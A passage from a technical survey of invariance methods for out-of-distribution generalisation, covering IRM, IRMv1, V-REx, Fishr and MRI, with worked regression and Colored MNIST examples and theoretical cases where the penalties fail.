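The combined method did best after the link disappeared, but two details weaken this result. First, the ordinary training baseline was probably poorly trained, because it scored only 0.71 in the first column, where a model that knew only the patient's sex would score about 0.86. Weights alone are a fairer comparison. Second, a model whose predictions were independent of sex given the diagnosis would have the same AUROC in both columns. The combined method drops by 0.10, so it still relies on sex. The conditional penalty drops by only 0.02, so it came closer to the intended invariance, but it was a less accurate classifier. The averages come from five runs, and the conditional penalty's results varied considerably between them.

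The two papers are therefore consistent. For anti-causal data, the conditional penalty is a good choice if every batch contains enough examples of each combination of label and nuisance. Weighting with a marginal penalty is better when some combinations are rare, but it needs at least some examples of each. For example, if every cow in the data stood on grass, weighting could not make up for the missing cows on sand. An unweighted marginal penalty suits causal data in which a common cause links the label to the nuisance.

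### When the nuisance carries useful information

Makar and colleagues assume that the network can recover the core feature exactly, whatever the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, consider inputs that mix the label with the nuisance. In their example, the input is two numbers, $y-z$ plus strong noise and $y+z$ plus weaker noise. Even in data where $y$ and $z$ are unrelated, the best predictor gives more weight to the less noisy number. The two contributions of $z$ then don't cancel, so the prediction depends on $z$. Balancing or weighting the data doesn't remove this dependence, which can make the model worse than one that ignores the input when the link between $y$ and $z$ changes. The sum of the two numbers avoids this problem because $z$ cancels.

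Puli and colleagues begin with the same weights as Makar and colleagues, or with a generative model that produces balanced data. They then require that, in the balanced data, the nuisance add no information about the label once the representation is known:

$$Y\perp Z\mid\phi(X).$$

The representation itself may still depend on the nuisance. Every representation of this kind provably predicts at least as well as ignoring the input, however the label and nuisance are related. Among these representations, the one with the most information about the label in the balanced data is provably the best for every such relationship.

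This requirement can preserve information that counterfactual invariance discards. Suppose tall grass hides the animals' legs, so the visible outline indicates the right animal in 95% of photographs on sand but only 70% on grass. A classifier that follows the outline keeps these accuracies however often cows stand on grass. This classifier violates conditional independence because its error rates differ between the backgrounds. To satisfy conditional independence, its accuracy on sand would have to fall to 70%, because it can't improve on grass, where the legs are hidden.

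Counterfactual invariance is stricter still. Moving a cow from sand to grass can change its outline to that of a camel, so only a constant prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Puli and colleagues' requirement allows a representation that contains both the outline and the background, so the classifier can be confident on sand and cautious on grass without assuming that cows are more common on one than the other.

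Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor doesn't always have the best worst-case performance. They give an example where the input is 1 only if both the label and the nuisance are 1. An input of 1 then means that the label is 1, but a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore it. This input would also fail Puli and colleagues' requirement, because when the input is 0, knowing the nuisance still helps to predict the label. It would meet the requirement if the nuisance were also visible, since the representation could then include both.

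Counterfactual invariance does not reduce worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and each nuisance value occurs with more than one label, as with an animal that is equally visible everywhere. Puli and colleagues' approach performs better when the nuisance affects how clearly the core feature shows and the network can detect which case applies. However, their approach lets the prediction for the same cow change when the cow is moved onto grass, so it is unsuitable when an individual's prediction must not change with the nuisance, as in a fairness rule about gender.

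## Invariance across environments and the IRM penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs environment labels instead of a description of the nuisance. It penalises reliance on any feature whose relationship with the target changes between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, where 80% and 90% of cows stand on grass. If cows and camels are equally common in both countries, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, then an animal photographed on grass is a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, while an animal shaped like a cow is a cow every time in both. Pooling the photographs hides this difference, because grass then predicts "cow" with 85% reliability. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling together data from different sources, arguing that it destroys the information that separates stable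 relationships from spurious ones.

### What makes a predictor invariant

Write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. A representation $\phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* if a single head $h$ minimises $R_e(h\circ\phi)$ in every environment at once. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best head is determined by the average label given the representation, so the definition is equivalent to

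$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\phi(X)=u]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\phi(X)=u]$$

for all environments $e,e'$ and every value $u$ that occurs in both. If cows have label 1 and camels 0, this average is the probability of a cow. A representation of the background violates the condition, because grass gives 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. A representation of the animal satisfies it.

This differs from matching the distribution of features, which treats the environment as the nuisance and applies the independence penalties of the previous section. If half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a classifier that is perfect in the first to 60% accuracy in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

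Matching distributions within each label can also wrongly penalise a representation. Suppose 10% of photographs in the first country and 40% in the second are too blurred to classify. In both countries, cows appear in half of all photographs and half of the blurred ones. A representation with the values "cow", "camel" and "unclear" satisfies the IRM condition, since "unclear" means a 50% chance of a cow in both countries. But 10% of cows are unclear in the first country and 40% in the second, so a conditional penalty would be positive.

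### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

$$X_1=\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

$X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Least squares gives these coefficients:

| Regression of $Y$ on | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
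|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is much less accurate in training. Its mean squared errors are 10 and 20, compared with less than 1 for the regression on both variables. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives $0.06X_1+0.94X_2$. If the variance of the noise in $X_2$ rises from 1 to 100 in a new environment with $\sigma^2=10$, the error of this predictor rises to 88, while the error of the regression on $X_1$ stays at 10.

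Minimising the error in the worst training environment doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the resulting predictor is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. In this example, every such weighting gives $X_2$ a large coefficient.

### Deriving the penalty

IRM searches for the most accurate invariant predictor:

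$$\min_{\phi,h}\sum_e R_e(h\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{\bar h}R_e(\bar h\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for one representation means training a new head to its optimum in every environment. The check has to be repeated at every training step because the representation changes. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the inner training with a single derivative.

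The derivation begins with squared error and a linear head $w$ on the representation $\phi$. The best head in environment $e$ is $w_e=\mathbb{E}_e[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}_e[\phi Y]$. The squared distance $\lVert w-w_e\rVert^2$ fails as a penalty for the representation $(X_1,\,cX_2)$ with the head $w=(1,0)$, where $c$ sets how strongly the representation depends on $X_2$. The penalty should be zero at $c=0$ and grow as $c$ moves away from zero. But as $c$ approaches zero, the second weight of $w_e$ becomes very large, and so does the penalty.

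Multiplying $w-w_e$ by the matrix $\mathbb{E}_e[\phi\phi^\top]$ removes the inverse. What remains is the amount by which $w$ violates the normal equations, the conditions that define a least-squares solution:

$$\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_e[\phi\phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}_e[\phi Y]\,\big\rVert^2 .$$

For $\sigma^2=10$ the two penalties are:

| $c$ | Distance to the best head | Violation of the normal equations |
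|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

The distance jumps as soon as $c$ becomes nonzero, then falls as the representation depends more on $X_2$. The violation is $100c^2$, which gradient descent can reduce to zero.

Like other penalties that depend on the scale of the activations, this one still falls if the network shrinks the representation and enlarges the head to match. Fixing the head prevents this. In principle, it doesn't limit the predictors the model can represent, because a change to the representation can offset any invertible change to the head. Training can therefore search only for representations whose best head is some fixed nonzero vector.

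In fact the fixed head can be the number 1. Consider a linear predictor with weights $v=\phi^\top w$, where $\phi$ is now a matrix. If $w$ is optimal in environment $e$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\phi\,\nabla R_e(v)=0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives

$$v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0 .$$

Conversely, if this holds in every environment, there is a matrix $\phi$ that maps all the gradients to zero and still allows the predictor $v$. The condition therefore identifies the linear invariant predictors exactly. Its left-hand side is the derivative of the loss when the whole output is multiplied by a number $w$, evaluated at $w=1$. The same derivative makes sense for a neural network $f$ and any convex loss, which gives IRMv1:

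$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Multiplying a classifier's output by $w$ makes every prediction more or less confident. A classifier that uses only the background and trains on both countries ends up 85% confident. That is too confident for the country where the background is right 80% of the time and not confident enough for the one where it is right 90% of the time, so the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to $w$ are about $+0.087$ and $-0.087$. ERM stops there because the derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, but the IRM penalty adds their squares, so it is positive.

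The penalty also finds the right answer in the regression. For $f=v_1X_1+v_2X_2$ the derivative is twice

$$\sigma^2\,(v_1^2+2v_1v_2+2v_2^2-v_1-2v_2)+v_2^2 .$$

This can be zero for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if the bracket and $v_2$ are both zero. That leaves $v_1^2=v_1$, so the only solutions are the predictor $X_1$ and the constant zero, and $X_1$ has the lower task loss. But its task loss is much higher than the ERM solution's, so its total loss is lower only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

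A predictor that outputs zero for every input has zero penalty on any data. The objective is also non-convex even for linear models, so the result can depend on where training starts. With small batches, squaring a noisy derivative overestimates the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying derivatives from two independent batches of the same environment.

### What the linear theory guarantees

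Two environments were enough in the regression, but the general guarantee needs more. Its assumptions are:

1. The label is a linear function of hidden core features plus noise, which has mean zero and is independent of those features.
2. The input is a linear mixture of the core features and other features, which may correlate with anything, including the noise.
3. A linear map can recover the core features from the input.
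4. The training environments are numerous and varied enough.

For an input with $d$ dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent directions it keeps), the last assumption requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments. They must also lie in "linear general position", which roughly means that each new environment rules out further predictors. If these assumptions hold, a representation that elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments does so across all environments.

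With $d=100$, a representation of rank 50 needs 53 environments and one of rank 1 needs 200. Nearly all sets of input covariances satisfy the condition on variety, but two random halves of one dataset do not, because they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by a recorded variable creates differences between the environments, though it can introduce new spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, and later work found counterexamples.

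They are also cautious about where IRM is useful. If some predictor makes no errors in any environment, minimising training error is a reasonable way to find it, although this may take data from many environments. Cow photographs are an example, since the animal determines the label. They also expect ERM to do well when people create the labels by looking at the inputs, because the relationship between input and label is then often stable. IRM should be more helpful when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a biopsy supplies the label for an X-ray.

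### Colored MNIST

The main experiment uses Colored MNIST, the dataset that the coloured digits in the SITAR experiments are based on. Both have the same two classes and 25% deliberately wrong labels. Each digit is red or green. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour therefore predicts the label in 85% of training images and shape in only 75%, so ERM has good reason to use colour.

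| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Under favourable settings, IRMv1 removes most of the dependence on colour without any colour labels, but those settings are difficult to find. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) report in *Fishr* that they came from a random search over 50 trials. The penalty weight is low until epoch 190 and then jumps to about 91,000. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues reused the settings in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) and marked results in their comparison as tuned on the test set.

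The timing of the jump matters a lot. Krueger and colleagues found that a strong penalty at the start of training pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned any useful features. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so every loss and its gradient are close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. ERM alone eventually drives the IRMv1 penalty towards zero in this way. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the weight when accuracy on validation data from the training environments starts to fall behind training accuracy, but they derived this rule from the same experiments and did not test it on another task.

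Colored MNIST also can't show that IRM is better than matching distributions within each label. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that both methods should work equally well on this dataset, because the digits and the label frequencies are the same in every environment.

### V-REx: equal risks

Krueger and colleagues propose a simpler penalty, the variance of the environments' average losses, or risks:

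$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

A colour rule has an error rate of 20% in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a shape rule has 25% in both. V-REx penalises the difference between environments, even if reducing it means doing worse in the easier one.

Equal risks are useful because risk is linear in the data distribution. Methods that minimise the worst risk, such as group DRO, protect against mixtures of the training environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time. The test environment, with 10% agreement, lies outside this range, but we can write it as 8 times the 80% environment minus 7 times the 90% environment, since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$. The same weights give the colour rule's error in the test environment, $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$. If a model has equal risk in both training environments, its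 predicted risk stays the same however far we extrapolate.

V-REx can also help when the mix of inputs changes between environments, a shift the IRM condition ignores. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their share of each class, digit or shade. V-REx did better than IRMv1 in all three. In a random search over 340 settings for each version, IRMv1 never beat chance under strong imbalance, while V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials respectively, so it was still hard to tune.

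V-REx can't distinguish reliance on a shortcut from an environment that is simply harder, because both make errors differ between environments. In the regression example, the predictor $X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal errors is the shortcut $X_2$, which has an error of 1 in both environments, so a strong penalty selects it. Krueger and colleagues derive the general version of this failure and confirm it on Arjovsky and colleagues' linear tasks. In one of these tasks, when the label noise varied between environments, the squared error on the weights of the non-causal variables averaged 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRMv1.

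### Fishr: equal gradient variances

Fishr compares how the loss gradients vary from example to example. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ in environment $e$ with respect to the network's weights, and $\bar g_e$ its average over the $n_e$ examples. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2,\qquad v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_i\,(g_e^i-\bar g_e)^2,$$

where the square applies to each coordinate separately, $m$ is the number of environments and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$. Gradient variance approximates the curvature of the loss, so the penalty encourages solutions where small changes to the weights have similar effects in every environment.

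Fishr is closely related to V-REx. For a binary classifier, the gradient with respect to the last layer's bias is the predicted probability minus the label. Near convergence, the variance of this gradient is the environment's mean squared error, so matching it across environments equalises the risks. For every other parameter in the last layer, Fishr matches a version of the squared error that counts examples more heavily when the corresponding feature is strong. Ramé and colleagues therefore call it a "feature-adaptive" V-REx. Fishr should have the same difficulty as V-REx with environments that differ in label noise.

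They compared the methods on Colored MNIST with the settings tuned for IRMv1, and also tested each network on grey digits:

| Method | Training | Test | Grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRMv1 | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, last layer only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

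The ERM network does better on grey digits than any of the others. It has learned the shapes but relies on colour when colour is available, much like the networks whose last layer Kirichenko and colleagues retrained.

The highest test accuracy, 73.8%, is weak evidence that the network ignores colour. A network that did so should be about equally accurate in training and testing, but this one is 8 points more accurate on the test images, where the link between colour and label is reversed. Krueger and colleagues warn that such a gap usually means the network has learned a rule like "predict the opposite of what the colour suggests". Fishr on the last layer alone has no such gap and takes much less computation.

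### MRI: equal outputs given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the condition. IRM requires the average label to be the same given the output, and their method, MRI, requires the average output to be the same given the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\mid Y]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\mid Y].$$

This is a weak form of conditional independence that compares only means, with the environment in place of the nuisance. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ be the same in every environment. With two environments, the penalty is

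$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_1[f(X)\,Y]-\mathbb{E}_2[f(X)\,Y]\big)^2 .$$

Huh and Baidya argue that this loses less than IRM does when simplified. The full IRM condition forces the environments to agree because each must match the same function of the output. IRMv1 keeps only an average of that condition within each environment, and these averages can differ. MRI-v1 compares the environments directly. For a linear model, its constraint is linear, so the problem is convex and training can't get stuck in a bad local solution. MRI-v1 provably removes all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the correlations between those features and the label vary enough.

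In Huh and Baidya's experiments on Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 23% test accuracy with an ordinary penalty, compared with 63% for MRI-v1. With an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the constraint's multiplier during training, IRMv1 reached 66% and MRI-v1 reached 65%. Much of the original difference therefore came from the optimisation method.

Accuracy can also hide some remaining dependence on colour. On a version with less label noise, the two methods had test accuracies of 91% and 90% with the augmented Lagrangian. But IRMv1's loss rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in testing, while MRI-v1's rose only from 0.25 to 0.29.

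MRI-v1 needs the labels and the core features to have the same distribution in every environment, but IRM does not. The regression example shows how much the choice of method depends on what varies between environments. The table gives the predictor each method selects with a very strong penalty. In the last two rows, $\sigma^2$ stays at 10.

| Difference between the two environments | IRMv1 | V-REx | MRI-v1 |
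|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2$ is 10 or 20 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Not applicable (the distribution of $Y$ changes) |
| Noise variance of $X_2$ is 1 or 4 | $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$ |
| $X_2$ is $Y$ or $2Y$, plus noise | $X_1$ or $-0.76X_1+0.59X_2$ | $0.24X_1+0.59X_2$ | $X_1$ |

In the second row, MRI-v1 has no effect because extra noise in $X_2$ doesn't change its average for a given label. In the last row, IRMv1 has two solutions with the same training loss, and V-REx selects a mixture because it happens to have equal errors in both environments. A third environment, where $X_2$ is $3Y$ plus noise, would rule out the wrong solutions for both methods. This agrees with Krueger and colleagues' theorem for linear models, which guarantees that equalising risks recovers the causes of the label if the environments include three different interventions on every input variable.

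## Theory of when the environment penalty fails

The case for IRM has four premises, and theorists have found counterexamples to all of them. The first is that IRMv1 finds predictors that satisfy the IRM definition, and the second is that the training environments differ enough to rule out every shortcut. The third is that the most accurate invariant predictor uses the right features, and the fourth is that a limited number of examples is enough to recognise it.

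### A predictor that uses colour and still has zero penalty

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each Colored MNIST image to two bits, shape $X_1$ and colour $X_2$. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The shape disagrees with the label in 10% of images in every environment. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

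They compare ERM with two versions of IRM. In the full version, the head can be any function. In the scalar version, which IRMv1 approximates, the head can only multiply the output by a number.

| Predictor | Output, both bits $+1$ | Output, shape $+1$, colour $-1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
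| IRM with a scalar head | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. IRM with a scalar head uses colour more than ERM does and has the highest test loss of the three. The published test loss of 0.28 for ERM seems to be a mistake, since the ERM outputs give 0.30, but the order of the three losses stays the same.

To see how this predictor satisfies the scalar condition, write it as $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. Let $a=0.8$ be the correlation between shape and label, and $b$ the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The derivative with respect to the scalar head is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[fY]$, which means

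$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b\,w_2 .$$

One solution that uses colour is

$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a}=0.625,\qquad w_2=\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}\approx0.331 .$$

With these weights, $w_1^2+w_2^2=\tfrac12$, $a\,w_1=\tfrac12$ and $2a\,w_1=1$. Both sides of the condition then equal $\tfrac12+b\,w_2$ for any $b$. The penalty is therefore zero in every environment that differs only in how reliable colour is, including the test environment.

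The full definition excludes this predictor, because the average label for a given output changes between environments:

| Bits | Output | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape $+1$, colour $+1$ | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape $+1$, colour $-1$ | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The output is slightly too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. An unrestricted head could correct each value separately, and would need different corrections in the two environments. A scalar head can only scale all the outputs together. This corrects one error but worsens the other, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the best multiplier is 1 in both environments.

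Adding training environments doesn't help if colour is about as reliable in them as in the existing ones. The scalar version selects this predictor as long as colour disagrees with the label in less than about 29% of images on average. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, since the predictor's weight on colour rises from 0.25 under ERM towards 0.33. Replacing the scalar with a linear head that takes more inputs doesn't help either, because all linear heads allow the same set of predictors, as Kamath and colleagues prove.

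The example is limited because all three predictors have the same sign as the shape. They make the same yes-or-no decisions, are right 90% of the time in every environment, and differ only in confidence. The extra solution also exists only when $a^2>\tfrac12$, which means label noise below 14.6% or above 85.4%. With cross-entropy, the noise has to be below about 7.7%. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the problem doesn't arise there.

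Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with 10% label noise. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did no worse than ERM, although the theory predicts that it would with an ideal optimiser. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately. A similar effect may explain why Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1 had a much higher test loss on their less noisy version of Colored MNIST, even though its accuracy was high.

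V-REx avoids this failure because the colour-based predictor has different losses in the two training environments. Among linear predictors, a very strong V-REx penalty selects $0.8X_1$, the full IRM solution. However, V-REx assumes that the label noise is the same in every environment.

### IRMv1 barely acts on a small shortcut

The two-bit example concerns the limit of very large $\lambda$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study what happens as $\lambda$ increases towards that limit. They use Landau theory, a method from physics that describes a phase transition by expanding the energy in powers of a small quantity, which here is how much the model uses a shortcut.

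They write the model's weight on a feature as a product $\beta=w\theta$, where $w$ controls how strongly the representation includes the feature and $\theta$ is the head's weight. For a single feature $X$ and squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is

$$\big(\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_e[X^2]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_e[XY]\big)^2 .$$

The penalty's lowest-order term contains $\beta^2=w^2\theta^2$, which is fourth order in the parameters, while the task loss contains $-w\theta\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$, which is second order. When $w$ and $\theta$ are both small, the task loss therefore dominates at any finite $\lambda$, and the penalty can't stop the shortcut from growing. Weight decay can, if the shortcut is weak enough. Under typical conditions, V-REx and Fishr also start at fourth order, so Wang and colleagues predict that they shrink a shortcut gradually without eliminating it.

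A penalty with a second-order term behaves differently. IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' average gradients, is one example. Suppose the background is the model's only feature, is $+1$ or $-1$, and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Without weight decay, the weight on the background that minimises the total loss is:

| $\lambda$ | IRMv1 | IGA |
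|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0 |

IGA reduces the weight steadily, to zero at $\lambda=35$. IRMv1 has almost no effect until $\lambda=50$, where the best weight suddenly drops from 0.685 to 0.015. This happens because the best weights in the two environments are 0.6 and 0.8, so the penalty is small near 0.7 as well as near zero, but larger in between. A training run that has already learned the shortcut can get stuck at a weight of about 0.69 even when $\lambda$ is well above 50.

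Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of path to the penalty's negative sixth-order term, and observed non-monotonic paths for IRMv1 in simple models and in neural networks. The formulas are exact only for the simple product model with squared loss, and they assume the network has already separated the features. Wang and colleagues also test ideal penalties that remove the shortcut and keep the stable feature, but these require knowing how sensitive each feature is to the environment. A finite set of training environments doesn't uniquely determine these sensitivities without further causal assumptions.

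### How many environments are enough?

Even a perfect optimiser for the full definition can fail if there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes unlimited data from each environment. Each example has core features with mean $y\mu_c$, which is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features with mean $y\mu_e$, which changes between environments. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the input is a mixture of them.

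Suppose there is one core feature with means $\pm1$, and two environmental features, grass and sky. Their means are $\pm(2,1)$ in the first environment and $\pm(1,2)$ in the second, and all noise has standard deviation 1. Grass and sky each change between environments, but their sum has means $\pm3$ in both. A head that uses the sum is therefore optimal in both environments.

| What the predictor uses | Error in training | Error if grass and sky reverse |
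|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of grass and sky | 1.7% | 98% |
| Core feature and sum | 1.0% | 93% |

All three predictors satisfy the IRM definition. IRM chooses the one with the lowest training loss, which is the third.

A third environment with means $\pm(2,2)$ would rule out the sum and every other combination of grass and sky. In general, an invariant combination $p$ has to satisfy $p^\top\mu_e=k\sigma_e^2$ in every environment, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise variance and $k$ is a constant. This gives one equation per environment and $d_e$ unknowns, one for each environmental feature. If there are at most $d_e$ environments and their means are linearly independent, a solution always exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in this linear model, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the predictor based on core features if and only if there are more than $d_e$ environments.

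This improves on Arjovsky and colleagues' condition. With 50 core and 50 environmental features, 51 environments are enough, compared with 53 under the earlier condition. If those 100 features generate images with a million pixels, the number of environments the earlier condition requires grows with the number of pixels, while the new one stays at 51. But 51 is still a lot of environments, and real photographs probably have many more than 50 environmental features.

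By contrast, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments identify every invariant predictor if the input can take only finitely many values, the head is unrestricted, and the probabilities vary as a smooth (analytic) function of some parameter. The two results are compatible because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, which makes an accidental match between two environments unlikely. Gaussian features can be combined in infinitely many directions, one of which will match.

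The smoothness assumption matters too. In another of the paper's examples, shape has 10% noise throughout the parameter's training range, but the noise level starts to change just outside that range, so even infinitely many training environments would not reveal the change.

### A nonlinear predictor that looks invariant only near the training data

Nonlinear models can fail even with many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no penalty in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere:

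1. Draw a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment, in the space of environmental features. Make each ball large enough to contain nearly all of that group's examples.
2. For inputs inside a ball, let the representation contain only the core features.
3. For all other inputs, let it contain every feature, and use the weights that ERM would learn.

Suppose there are 500 environmental features, each with standard deviation 1. A typical example then lies about 22.4 units from its group's mean. Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound implies that balls with a radius of 27.4 miss fewer than two training examples in ten million. Only the missed examples contribute to the gradients in the penalty, so the penalty is tiny.

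In a new environment whose means are 20 units from all the old ones, examples typically lie $\sqrt{20^2+500}=30$ units from an old mean, which is outside the balls. The predictor therefore uses ERM's weights on nearly all of them. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error can exceed 97%. A validation set from the training environments wouldn't reveal the problem, because finding even one example outside the balls would take millions of images. The same construction works against V-REx and similar penalties.

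Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, but the theorem shows only that the IRMv1 objective hardly distinguishes this predictor from a truly invariant one. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find this predictor, which has to detect whether an input resembles the training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. If the same backgrounds appeared in every environment with different labels, a model could not treat the training environments as separate regions of the input space.

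In *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) obtain a guarantee for nonlinear models by assuming much more about how the data are generated. Their method, iCaRL, first trains an autoencoder variant to recover the hidden features behind the input. It then tests which of these features directly cause the label and trains a classifier on those alone. These separate steps replace IRM's two-level optimisation problem.

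The first step works if the hidden features, given the label and the environment, follow a distribution from a broad exponential family. The method also assumes that the process turning hidden features into inputs never changes, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the link between the label and its direct causes is the same in every environment. The last assumption makes the method a poor fit for anti-causal data such as film reviews, where the text may contain effects of the label but none of its causes.

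### Core features that fully determine the label

Invariance can also fail to single out the core features when those features are perfectly reliable. Suppose the animal $c$ and the background $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the animal always matches the label. The representation $c+0.5z$ has four possible values, each of which determines the label. The average label for each value is therefore the same in every environment, so the representation satisfies the IRM definition even though it contains the background.

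This does no harm as long as backgrounds in new environments have the same values as in training. A cow on sand has a score of $0.5$, which is still positive. But if a new environment has much brighter sand, with $z=-3$, a cow there has a score of $-0.5$ and the model classifies it as a camel.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analyse this case for linear classifiers in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call the core features *fully informative* when the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Then both ERM and IRM succeed if the training data cover all the values that the core and spurious features can take at test time. If the training data cover only the core features' values, both can fail. If the core features' values aren't covered either, no method can guarantee success, because nothing in the data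 determines where the boundary should lie for new kinds of animal.

For the middle case, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which selects the lowest-entropy representation among those with a low enough loss. If the background matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data, the representation $c$ has an entropy of 1 bit and $c+0.5z$ has about 1.61 bits, so the bottleneck selects the animal alone. It works here with ERM as well as IRM, since the environments aren't needed to tell the two representations apart.

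The guarantee requires the core features to separate the classes with a margin, and their values at test time to stay within the range seen in training. The spurious features must also vary in ways that the core features don't determine, because otherwise dropping them wouldn't lower the entropy. Entropy is hard to compute, so the practical version penalises the variance of the representation. Like other penalties that depend on scale, this one falls if the network merely shrinks the representation.

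The bottleneck can't replace IRM when the core features are only partly informative. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour each have an entropy of 1 bit, but colour predicts the training labels better. Selecting features for low entropy and low loss would favour colour, so only the invariance condition can exclude it.

### Several invariant predictors to choose from

In another example from Kamath and colleagues, IRM identifies all the invariant predictors but selects the wrong one. Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each have the value $-1$, $0$ or $+1$. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. The features' joint relationship with the label changes between environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

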